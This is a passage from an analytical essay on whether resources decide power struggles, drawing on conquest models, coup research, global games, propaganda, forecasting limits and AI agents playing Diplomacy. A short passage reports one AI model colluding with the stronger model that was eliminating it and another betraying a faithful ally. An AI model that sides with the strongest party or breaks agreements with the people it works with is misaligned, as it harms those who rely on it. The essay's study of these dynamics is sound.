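When *m* is 2, wealth compounds slowly. The richest ruler's chance of winning rises from 45% to 53%, and everyone else's falls. When *m* is extremely large, the larger army wins every battle, so the order of moves matters more. If the ruler with 4 units is drawn first, they can beat the ruler with 3, then use the combined 7 units to beat the ruler with 5, and then use 12 to beat the ruler with 10. The ruler with 4 also gains if the ruler with 3 moves first and attacks them, because the attacker loses and gives up their resources. The richest ruler therefore has only a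 one in three chance of winning overall.

The richest ruler does better if others can act between attacks. Dziubiński and colleagues compared rulers who could keep attacking with rulers who had to stop after each war, using examples with ten kingdoms and *m* = 8. The richest ruler gained much more when rulers had to stop, because a middling ruler could no longer overtake the richest in a single campaign.

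Geography can matter as much as wealth. A fairly rich ruler whose neighbours are all richer has little chance when *m* is large, while a poorer one with weak neighbours can grow by conquering them first. In a party or a government, the equivalent of a weak neighbour might be a small faction whose members are easy to recruit.

When *m* is below 1, peace may last, because each ruler fears that one war would start a series of others. Peace is more likely when resources are fairly equal, because everyone else wants to fight for a single very rich kingdom.

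In a 2020 revision, Dziubiński and colleagues also let the other rulers form a defensive alliance when someone is about to attack, which can deter the richest ruler. If *m* is 2 and there is no alliance, the ruler with 10 units has a 92% chance of beating the ruler with 3 and can expect to end that war with 11.9 units. If the rulers with 3, 4 and 5 units pool their 12 units in defence, the attacker has only a 41% chance of winning and can expect to end with 9.0 units, so it does not attack. The revision also covers wars that destroy resources. This destruction can make a poor country between two powerful ones not worth conquering.

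So wealth compounds when superior resources are decisive enough, winners can use what they capture, and the other factions don't combine in time. Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence on how large *m* usually is. They cite Clausewitz's view that an army twice as large as its enemy almost never lost, which would suggest that *m* is about 4 or more for battles. It could be quite different for elections and party struggles.

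Their historical example is the unification of China in 221 BC. Seven states had fought for more than two centuries when Qin, which had reorganised its whole society for war, conquered the other six within ten years. Qin had an estimated 800,000 soldiers in this period, as many as Chu, while its six rivals together had an estimated 2.9 million. Qin started with Han, one of the two smallest, and befriended distant states while it attacked near ones. Its first invasion of Chu, with 200,000 men against about 500,000, failed. It invaded again the next year with 600,000 men and succeeded.

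This fits the conquest model better than the coalition model, but it doesn't show that resources prevail under equal planning. The six rivals had 3.6 times as many soldiers as Qin but did not use them together. With near-perfect advisers, they might have seen the danger in time. But they would still have had to decide who should send troops to save Han, and each would have preferred that the others do it.

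### What happens when AI agents play Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game usually played with seven countries, tests these ideas without dice. Players make alliances, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack succeeds if it has more support than the defence.

The seven countries in Diplomacy are not equally strong. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that human players averaged 18.2% of the points as Turkey and 11.0% as Austria. An equal share would be 14.3%. SearchBot, an AI agent that played against people, scored 14.6% as Turkey and 31.4% as Austria. It played fewer than 20 games with each country, against weaker opponents, so these results don't show which country would win if everyone played well.

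Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, comes closer. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a version of Diplomacy set among the same seven Chinese states. Each state started with two to four armies, and its agent's instructions described a distinct character. In the basic set-up, Yan won 7 of 11 games.

Chan then changed only the instructions for Han, the smallest and weakest state, by giving its agent fortune-telling texts to interpret. Han never won, but the winners among the other states changed.

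| Text given to Han | Games | Most frequent winner | Qin's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarot cards | 10 | Qin | 5 |
| The *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination | 10 | Yan and Chu | 0 |
| A partly scrambled *I Ching* | 10 | Qi | no more than 5 |

The map and the starting armies were the same in every game. Han's failure suggests that a state can be too weak to win, but starting resources did not determine which of the other states won. The agents remembered earlier games under the same conditions, so the games in each row form one long history, and an accident in an early game could have affected all the later ones. Chan describes Claude's default style as risk-averse and defensive, so these agents were equally skilled but may not have played near-optimally.

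AI agents may also fail to unite against the strongest. In one game in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the model Kimi-K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's more capable o3 played Russia. As o3 eliminated it, Kimi-K2 accepted defeat graciously and offered o3 intelligence on the other players. In another game, against a weaker model, Kimi-K2 invaded Italy although Italy had kept every agreement. If advisers behaved like this, the strong would do much better than they do in the three-person duel.

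With three or more factions, better play might not make resources decisive. DORA, an agent that learned without human examples, beat top human players in a two-country version of Diplomacy, winning all 13 games as Austria and scoring 73% as France. In the seven-country game, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found evidence of several equilibria, so a strategy that works well among one kind of player can do badly among another. In a two-sided fight over a fixed prize, an equilibrium strategy guarantees each side at least its equilibrium result, whatever the other side does. A faction with several rivals generally lacks that guarantee, so even a perfect adviser would have to guess which equilibrium the others were playing.

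## When power rests on what people expect others to do

A general controls three battalions only as long as the soldiers obey, and most soldiers obey partly because they expect the others to. If each came to believe that the rest would desert, the general would still have trucks and ammunition but nobody to use them. Legitimacy is just as fragile where people obey a ruler because they expect everyone else to. So it isn't obvious that legitimacy and command over troops are resources.

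The economist Roger Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes a game in which players with name tags sit in a circle and each writes down one player's name without consulting the others. If they all write the same name, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, a stranger puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The players may well all name the person with the crown, even though the crown doesn't change the payments. It creates what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too.

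The crown is a resource in one sense, since its wearer had it before the game began and could not have gained it by planning. But it helps its wearer only because of what the other players expect. Myerson points out that where leaders traditionally carry a staff, the players might ignore the crown and name whoever holds the staff. The crown also matters only if the players want to agree. If each player were paid for every appearance of his own name, all of them would write their own names and the crown would make no difference.

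Legitimacy and command are resources that depend on what people expect others to do. Unlike a warehouse full of shells, they can disappear without anyone spending or destroying them. A fair test of the claim that resources are decisive should therefore count expectations as resources only if an observer could have measured them before the struggle.

Planning can also create some of this loyalty. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes another of Myerson's models, in which followers fear that a leader will not repay them once he has won. The leader can recruit more followers if he accepts limits on his power and they will support him only while he respects those limits. To that extent, a well-advised leader can gain command over followers during a struggle.

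### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that a coup is a coordination problem. Officers want above all to end up on the same side as their colleagues, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. Singh rejected two older views. One, which Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates with Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more competent side wins. The other treats it as a kind of election in which officers back the side they agree with.

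Expectations about who will win can override an officer's politics. Suppose a colonel values being on the winning side at 2 if he likes that side and at 1 if he doesn't, and values being on the losing side at 0. He dislikes the plotters, who will win with probability *q*. Joining them is worth *q* to him and opposing them is worth 2(1 − *q*), so he joins if *q* is above two thirds. A colonel who likes the plotters joins if *q* is above one third. Their politics therefore lead them to different choices only when *q* is between one third and two thirds. Both join the plotters above that range and oppose them below it.

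Singh collected all the known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and, according to Good Authority, a political science site, drew on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They thought of their own interests and of their soldiers, whom they did not want to lose in a hopeless fight. This would explain why coups tend to involve little bloodshed and why plotters rush to seize the radio station. Singh advises plotters to announce on air that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them, which may make it true. He says they shouldn't waste time justifying themselves.

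His most striking case is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had the support of the high command and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off the attack on parliament and soon gave up.

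Singh's statistics are less convincing than his cases. He found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and argued that this is because they are better able to make victory look certain. But Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, that senior officers may simply control more troops. And in Ghana in 1967, plotters confused the high command but failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Seizing Power*.

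Orbach raises a different objection, that officers' expectations depend on ideology. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided commanders were starting to think the revolt would succeed. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. His generals regarded his word as final and knew that the others did too, so no one with influence could keep supporting the rebels. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that the army would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, and people stopped believing the plotters' assurances of wide support once they knew he had survived.

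These cases fit Singh's mechanism but not his view that ideology is unimportant. Officers knew what to expect from one another because they shared beliefs about who was entitled to rule. Legitimacy was therefore a resource the emperor had before the coup began. Anderson (2016) makes a similar point about countries in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. Where bloodless coups are routine, officers can expect their colleagues to accept another one, but in a country like Chile before 1973, a coup was a complete break with what people thought legitimate.

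### One regime, two outcomes

In a standard model of revolts, a regime has strength θ, between 0 and 1, and falls if the share of citizens who attack it reaches θ. A citizen who attacks loses *c*, also between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls, ending up with 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure. A citizen who stays at home gets 0.

Suppose θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If all the others attack, the regime will fall and each citizen gains by joining in, but a citizen who attacks alone loses *c* because the regime will survive. Everyone attacking and everyone staying at home are therefore both equilibria, whether θ is 0.1 or 0.9.

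The role of expectations counts against the claim that resources decide power struggles. A regime that a tenth of the population could bring down may survive because people expect it to, and one that only nine tenths could bring down may fall because people expect it to. Neither outcome requires anyone to make a mistake, since near-optimal play requires only that citizens respond well to what they expect.

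### How private doubts leave a single outcome

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found that a little uncertainty can remove this ambiguity. They studied "global games", in which each player sees the situation with a small private error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea and extends it to large populations.

In the model of revolts, suppose each citizen receives a private signal, equal to θ plus a random error that differs from person to person. Citizens whose signals suggest that the regime is about to fall by itself will attack whatever anyone else does. Those with slightly higher signals know that such people probably exist, which makes an attack look safer, so they attack too, and so on up the scale. At the other end, citizens who think the regime could survive an attack by the whole population stay at home, which makes those with slightly lower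 signals more cautious. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, *x\**. Citizens attack if their signals are below it and stay at home if their signals are above it. The regime falls if its strength is at or below a corresponding threshold, θ\*.

To find θ\*, consider a citizen whose signal is exactly at the cut-off. This person is like a student who knows her own exam mark but nothing about how the class did, so she could equally well be at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The citizen therefore thinks that the share of others with lower signals, who will attack, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share reaches θ\* is 1 − θ\*. At the cut-off, attacking must be exactly as good as staying at home, so the chance of success must equal the cost:

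1 − θ\* = *c*, and so θ\* = 1 − *c*

The algebra confirms this. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private errors, and let Φ be the bell-curve function from the model of skill and chance. When the regime's strength is exactly θ\*, the share of citizens who attack is Φ((*x\** − θ\*)/σ), which must equal θ\*. The citizen at the cut-off believes the probability that the regime will fall is Φ((θ\* − *x\**)/σ), which must equal *c*. These two values of Φ always add to 1, so θ\* = 1 − *c*.

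If *c* is 0.6, regimes stronger than 0.4 survive and weaker ones fall. When the private errors are tiny, nearly everyone attacks a regime of strength 0.39 and almost nobody attacks one of strength 0.41.

This result is the best support the theory of expectations gives to the argument from equal skill. Every citizen plans perfectly, and strength alone separates the regimes that survive from those that fall. This fits the predictive reading, but the support is limited because the strength a regime needs depends on the cost of attacking it. A regime of strength 0.5 is safe when that cost is 0.6 and falls when it is 0.4, so a new law on punishing protesters can matter as much as a new regiment. The threshold also depends on how many opponents are committed. If a tenth of citizens always attack and everyone knows it, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

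The model treats the regime's strength, θ, as fixed, so θ can include only what remains when people's expectations change, such as thick walls, cash or a foreign garrison. Soldiers' loyalty doesn't count, because it is the result of a similar game among the soldiers.

### Public news and propaganda

The single threshold depends on people relying mainly on private information. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, give the exact condition when citizens also share a common estimate of the regime's strength. If the shared estimate has variance 1/α and the private signals have variance 1/β, there is always a single equilibrium only if

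β ≥ α²/(2π)

If the shared estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the private signals must have a standard deviation of about 0.10 or less to remove the ambiguity. If the shared estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.1, the limit for the private signals falls to about 0.025. Better public information can therefore bring back the ambiguity unless private information improves much faster.

Even when there is only one threshold, public news can move it a long way. The figures below follow from their equations, with *c* set to 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.2 for the shared estimate and 0.05 for the private signals.

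| Shared estimate of the regime's strength | Best guess of a citizen whose own signal is 0.4 | Regimes that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | Weaker than 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | Weaker than 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | Weaker than 0.24 |

The news hardly changes what this citizen thinks about the regime, but it has a large effect because everyone has heard it and each person considers how the others will react. With the same troops and money, a regime of strength 0.4 falls after bad public news and survives after good.

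Rulers therefore have good reason to manipulate what people hear. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) discusses a 2013 model by the economist Chris Edmond, in which a regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger in everyone's private signals. Citizens know it can do this but cannot tell how much of its apparent strength is real, so the propaganda can still work. Edmond found that if the number of sources stays the same, more precise signals can make a regime harder to overthrow, because people react more strongly to a message the regime has distorted. Additional sources make it easier to overthrow, unless controlling many sources takes few extra resources compared with controlling a few.

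Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens take their signals at face value. If the private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1 and *c* is 0.6, a regime that makes itself look stronger by 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.32. An opposition leader can push the signals in the other direction, but the two efforts don't simply cancel out, because near the point of collapse the regime stops paying for propaganda while the opposition continues. In their model, the regime stops because it gains almost nothing from barely surviving, whereas the opposition continues because it gains a fixed prize from a collapse. A real ruler who expected to go to prison after losing power would probably continue the propaganda.

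Rigged elections can serve the same purpose. In a model that Egorov and Sonin summarise, citizens know the ruler has inflated the result but still treat an overwhelming victory as a sign of real support.

The global-games result restores a role for resources, but public information reduces that role. A faction that controls what everyone hears at the same time can win with less strength than the theory would otherwise require. This often helps incumbents, because control of the state broadcaster is a form of position. The Turkish coup plotters of 2016 seized a major television station and broadcast that they had taken over, but this did not help them. President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

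### The default advantage and how it fails

Incumbents also have an advantage because everyone is already used to obeying them. Myerson illustrates this with a taxi passenger who drops $20, the exact fare, on the ground between her and the driver. Each can claim the money or walk away, and if both claim it, they have a fight that costs them both. In one equilibrium the driver claims it and she leaves, and in another she claims it and he leaves. In a third, they choose at random. If each minute of arguing costs each of them $1, they argue for about ten minutes on average, and neither gains anything on average. If she were a pedestrian who had never been in the taxi, the options and payoffs would be the same, but both would expect her to keep her money.

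The ride settles the matter because both know it happened, and being in office can work the same way. If everybody expects the president to stand firm and the challenger to give way, a perfect adviser will tell the challenger to give way, even if the two are equally strong. This supports the idea that incumbents do well when both sides play equally well, but it doesn't establish the incumbent reading, because the same convention already protects incumbents when people plan badly.

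Surviving a challenge strengthens the default. In the repeated game that Angeletos and colleagues study, a failed attack shows everyone that the regime was not as weak as some had hoped, and it is then always an equilibrium for nobody to attack again. But new private information can make another attack possible. In the last row of the table above, a regime of strength 0.3 survives the first attack. As citizens learn more, the highest possible threshold moves towards 0.4, so the regime may fall later, or it may last for ever because nobody expects anyone else to attack. A calm period can therefore become dangerous even if the regime's strength stays the same.

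Expectations can change very quickly. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can then bring down a government that seemed secure. Suppose an army has ten colonels, and the first will rebel alone, the second if one other has rebelled, the third if two have, and so on. All ten end up in revolt. If the second colonel needs two others instead of one, only the first rebels. Counting tanks would not reveal this difference between the two armies.

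*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) presents a model suggesting that a state may be most likely to collapse when its leader is most powerful. Factions that stay in the state pool their income and divide it according to power. Richer factions gain power, so the leader's share keeps growing until the weakest factions would do better outside the state, even though leaving is costly. Each departure makes the remaining members poorer, and eventually one departure sets off all the rest. The model therefore produces long periods of growth followed by sudden collapse.

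Lawson and Oak did not fit the model to data, and its factions plan poorly. Each assumes that the others will carry on as before, and the leader never offers better terms to a faction that is about to leave. A well-advised leader would probably share more and avoid the collapse. But well-advised factions would see that others were close to leaving, and might leave sooner themselves. The model is therefore better evidence that apparent strength can mislead than that near-optimal play would bring rulers down.

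### When every officer and citizen has a good adviser

An excellent adviser can tell a colonel to join whichever side the other colonels will join, but it still has to predict which side that is. If the advisers all know the facts and know that the others know them, the version of the model with two equilibria applies, and better reasoning won't help them predict which one will occur.

The advisers' effect depends largely on whether they give people the same information. Advisers with independent sources would make private signals more precise and so help to produce a single threshold of actual strength below which the regime falls. But if most people consult the same AI model, and it draws on the same news, its estimate is public information. Suppose everyone knows that the model's estimate of the regime's strength is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and people's private signals are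 equally precise. If *c* is 0.6, there is one equilibrium in which practically every regime with a strength between 0 and 1 survives and another in which practically every one falls.

A shared adviser could also take the crown's role in coordinating officers. If it recommends the same side to every officer, and they all know this, each does best to follow the recommendation. Whoever can influence that recommendation would then have more power than a general with several divisions, at least until officers began to suspect the influence. This position would be new, and an AI company might hold it instead of the government.

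Better reasoning does not fully protect people from manipulation either. Egorov and Sonin give an example in which citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one. If they think there is a 30% chance that theirs is strong, they will remove him unless they learn more. He sets up a press that always reports that he is strong if he is, and reports the same three times in seven if he is weak. The press then reports strength 60% of the time, and half of those reports are true, which is just enough for perfectly rational citizens to keep him. The ruler must let the press publish bad news often enough for its good news to be believed.

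Challengers might gain the most if their advisers could coordinate. When the regime's strength is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, nobody attacks, although each would gain 0.4 if all did. Advisers that could exchange reliable pledges, such as "I will go if half the others go", would remove the fear of acting alone, and with it much of the incumbent's default advantage. The regime's adviser would presumably respond with false pledges and arrests. Existing technology offers some support for this. Egorov and Sonin cite evidence that social media increased anti-government protest mainly by making it easier to coordinate, and that mobile phone coverage raised the probability of protest by more than half its average level.

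In the model, however, only those who take part in a successful revolt benefit from it. In reality, everyone may benefit from the new government, so an adviser to a selfish citizen might recommend staying home while others take the risk. Egorov and Sonin describe a field experiment in Hong Kong which suggests that people do think this way. Potential protesters treated other people's participation as a substitute for their own. If every adviser gave this advice, the regime would survive. Officers have less reason to stay out of a coup, because the winners can promote those who helped them and punish those who waited.

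AI could also remove the coordination problem by replacing the people who have to coordinate. Forethought notes that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI systems loyal to one person would end this dependence. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that officials and soldiers help keep governments accountable by refusing or delaying orders. A ruler with an army of obedient machines wouldn't need to worry about what soldiers expected each other to do. Command over troops would then be a resource like ammunition, and the claim that resources decide power struggles would be much stronger than it is for human armies.

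## How much chance remains after good planning

A ruler with an army of obedient machines could still lose power because of bad weather, a failed radio or a secret that nobody guessed. The predictive reading holds only if the stronger side's lead is large compared with the residual uncertainty, which is the chance that remains in an outcome however well all sides plan.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

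Hidden information, small accidents and failures in carrying out a plan all make outcomes uncertain. Better planning reduces the uncertainty from some of these sources much more than from others.

A faction rarely knows which officers its rival has bribed or what the rival will do next. As in bargaining, better advice may not help much, because a well-advised rival also keeps its secrets better. And if the rival chooses its target at random, as the colonel did in the example of the palace and the station, the faction can't find out the target in advance.

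In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hidden information in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations trade, make alliances and fight. AI models read reports on a game and forecast things such as each civilisation's wealth and military strength. On a scale where 0 means no better than extending recent trends and 1 means perfect, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.33 when the reports covered every civilisation and 0.19 when they covered only what one civilisation could see. Character was even harder to judge. A statistical method that used 33 measures of recent behaviour identified which of two civilisations had more of a trait, such as aggression, only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

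Small accidents matter most when their effects grow. In July 1944 an officer at Hitler's headquarters apparently moved a briefcase containing a bomb out of his way, which put a thick table support between the bomb and Hitler. Better information helps little against accidents like this. If the errors in a forecast double every week, knowing the starting situation ten times more precisely keeps the forecast useful for only about three more weeks. Li and colleagues made changes to saved Freeciv games that should have had no real effect, but the changes altered 44% of the later figures the researchers compared, apparently by shifting the random numbers that the game drew afterwards.

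The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for whatever makes simple things difficult in war, such as tired horses, bad roads and late messengers. Suppose a coup needs ten steps to go right, and each has an independent 95% chance of success. The plan then works only 60% of the time. A good planner might find a version with five steps, which works 77% of the time, or prepare an equally reliable backup for each of the ten, which raises the figure to 98%.

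Planning can therefore reduce friction a great deal, but backups take people and money. The richer side can afford more of them, so resources also help limit friction. Some precautions will be wasted. In one of Li and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Sol advised a tax rise to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the tax slowed the civilisation's research.

### How much forecasters still get wrong

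Forecasting tournaments give a rough measure of how much uncertainty remains. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. The bots had nearly caught up with the professionals, but there were too few questions to show whether the two teams were equally good.

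These points only compare the two teams. Measuring absolute error requires another metric, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives such figures for ForecastBench, an ongoing test that takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.083 on 57 of these market questions. A forecaster who gave the more likely answer a 91% chance every time, and was right 91% of the time, would score about the same. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that an AI system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 on a different set of 64 live questions.

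ForecastBench also publishes an index that adjusts for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, an uninformed guess scores 50% on this index and a perfect forecast scores 100%. In August 2026 the best AI system on market questions, Cassi, scored 76.6% and the superforecasters scored 75.6%, which correspond to typical misses of 23 and 24 percentage points after the adjustment. The superforecasters' unadjusted score of 0.083 corresponds to a typical miss of about 29 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* treats such results as a tie and warns that the human forecasts date from 2024.

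Power struggles are probably harder to predict than the superforecasters' questions. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and people seldom fight over an office when the result is that clear. If power struggles were equally predictable, the favourite would win about nine times in ten. That would come close to the predictive reading, provided the favourite was also the side with more resources.

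Power struggles can also last much longer than a forecasting tournament. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, points out in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) found that AI models' errors in forecasting cities, technologies and treasuries in the strategy game Freeciv were 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

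Forecasts of armed conflict need to be compared with the base rate, because most tense situations don't get much worse in any given fortnight. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. AI systems had to forecast whether deaths over the next 14 days would be more than 30% above the recent two-week level, which happened in 21% of cases. Without knowing anything about the particular war, a forecaster could be right 79% of the time by always answering "no", or get a Brier score of 0.17 by always giving a probability of 21%.

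The problem is worse for coups, which are rarer. If one country in fifty has a coup each year, a forecast of 2% for every country gets an excellent score of 0.02 but doesn't give any ruler a warning. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) observes that people rarely anticipate the collapse of a regime, even though such a collapse involves much of society. It suggests the cause may be a fundamental limit on prediction rather than a lack of information.

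Another possible cause is that forecasters trust trends too much. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) notes that AI models can do well by extending trends in Freeciv until a war, a conquest or a change of regime breaks them. Lee and colleagues report an analysis of treasury forecasts made 180 to 210 turns ahead, in which about half of the treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

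### Why forecast error overstates chance

An error as large as that must come mainly from the forecaster. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability *f*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of a part due to chance and a part due to the forecaster's mistake. If the true probability is 70% and the forecast is 90%, the expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Since the second part can't be negative, the average squared error over many questions is an upper bound on the part due to chance.

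When someone else does better on the same questions, it suggests that a forecaster's error was not all chance. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 questions, better than the market prices' 0.100, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Metaculus describes a more extreme case, in which the question was how AI bots would rank in one of its tournaments. The professionals gave the event a probability of 0.7%, the bots gave it 81%, and it happened. The professionals had relied too heavily on the bots' poor early rankings. The bots were closer partly because they had failed to find those rankings and their forecasts were optimistic about AI.

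Researchers can measure chance more directly in a computer game. Li and colleagues restarted Freeciv from 92 saved points, eight times each, with new random numbers. They estimated that a forecaster who knew everything except the future random numbers would score about 0.68 on the scale from trend (0) to perfection (1). The best AI model scored 0.37. Roughly half of that model's remaining error was therefore due to chance, and better knowledge or reasoning could have removed the other half.

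Nobody can replay a real struggle in this way. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that error is irreducible only relative to the information someone has, and that we can't know when we have removed all the reducible error. A general's doctor, for example, might foresee a heart attack that his rivals could only treat as chance. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) similarly concludes that in practice even the best model will almost certainly fall short of the theoretical limit.

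The upper bound also applies only to struggles as people fight them now. If every faction had an adviser that excelled at concealment, the outcome could become harder to forecast, even for another excellent adviser.

Planning also requires predicting what would happen if a faction did one thing instead of another, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in late 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top human forecasters. Li and colleagues asked models to predict the effects of changes such as giving a civilisation more gold. For nearly all the models, these predictions were less accurate on average than predicting no effect. A faction with such an adviser may therefore have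 a good idea of where events are heading without knowing how its own best move would change them.

### When strength averages out luck

Someone who thinks structural resources are decisive could accept all this and reply that luck averages out. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the general point with air, whose molecules move chaotically while the gas as a whole obeys a simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature. Luck mostly cancelled out in the same way in the model battles between large fleets.

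In the gambler's ruin problem from mathematics, two sides each stake one unit per round, and the winner takes both, until one side has nothing. Suppose the weaker side starts with 20 units and the stronger side with 80. If each round is a fair coin toss, the weaker side ends with 20 units on average. Since it must end with either 100 or nothing, it wins 20% of the time.

Now suppose the weaker side has a 49% chance in each round. If *p* is its chance of winning a round and *q* is its chance of losing one, its overall chance of victory is

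[1 − (*q*/*p*)²⁰] / [1 − (*q*/*p*)¹⁰⁰]

which is only 2.3%. The disadvantage in each round is tiny, but the struggle lasts nearly 900 rounds on average, so it has many opportunities to add up.

The weaker side does much better if it can raise the stakes. Under bold play, it stakes everything it has, or just enough to reach 100 units if that is less. It starts by staking 20. If it wins, it stakes 40, and if it wins again, it has 80 and stakes the 20 it still needs. If it loses that round, it has 60 and stakes 40, and another loss takes it back to 20. Its chance of victory, *V*, therefore satisfies

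*V* = *p*²[*p* + *q*(*p* + *qV*)]

With *p* at 49%, *V* is about 19%, and the struggle lasts only two rounds on average. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no other staking method gives a better chance when the rounds are unfavourable.

The table shows the weaker side's chance of winning the whole struggle with different stakes.

| Weaker side's chance in each round | 1 unit per round | 5 units per round | Bold play |
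|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 56% | 27% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 49% | 2.3% | 14% | 19% |
| 45% | About 1 in 10 million | 2.3% | 15% |

A contest of many small rounds favours the side more likely to win each one, even if that side starts with only a fifth of the resources. So more rounds help the richer side only if its resources improve its odds in each round. If the rounds are even and its resources only let it survive more losses, its chance of winning overall is proportional to its share of the resources. This may be why guerrillas, who are usually weaker overall, tend to avoid big battles and instead repeat small ambushes in which they have the advantage.

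The weaker side doesn't always have to risk everything at once. If it has a 49% chance of winning each round, raising its stake from one unit to five recovers most of the overall chance of winning that it lost because of its slightly worse odds.

Accidents and friction tend to cancel out in a long struggle because they vary from round to round, but uncertainty about which side is really stronger does not cancel out. Suppose the weaker side's chance is either 51% in every round or 47% in every round, and nobody knows which, with both equally likely. The average is still 49%, but with one-unit stakes the weaker side now wins the struggle 28% of the time instead of 2.3%.

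A well-advised side with worse odds in each round will want a few large gambles, while its opponent will want many small rounds, so it matters who controls the number of rounds. A government can keep its ministers in several places so that no single raid captures them all, or split a disputed reform into twenty minor votes. Plotters who surprise it can still force everything into one night. In an election, the law usually fixes the number of rounds, though some prime ministers can choose when to hold the next one. Many incumbents have more control over the rounds because of their position, an advantage that a count of troops or money would miss.

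The odds also depend on what each side loses in a failed round. In the gambler's ruin problem both sides stake the same amount, but a single successful coup can remove a ruler, while the movement behind the plotters may survive many failures. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the movement can make up to twenty, the ruler has a 64% chance of falling. After its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Rulers can reduce this danger by punishing failed attempts so severely that few plotters get a second one.

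## Whether the possible moves can be listed in advance

A ruler can prepare only for the kinds of attempt to take power that someone has thought of. In the examples so far, the players have chosen from a fixed list of moves. The colonel, for instance, could attack either the palace or the broadcasting station. A real colonel might instead found a political party, call for a new constitution or offer a neighbouring country a port in return for its support.

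If nobody can list the possible moves, the idea of near-optimal play has a problem, because judging a plan means comparing it with the alternatives. A faction may follow the best plan anyone has thought of and still lose to a move nobody had considered.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe several ways losers can upset an apparently stable result. They can add or remove an option, change what people think the dispute is about, change the rules, take the decision to a different body, or leave. For example, a party leader who expects to lose a vote among the party's members of parliament might ask the party's wider membership to decide.

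### How the order of votes picks the winner

Suppose three equally large blocs in a party have to choose a leader from A, B and C.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | A | B | C |
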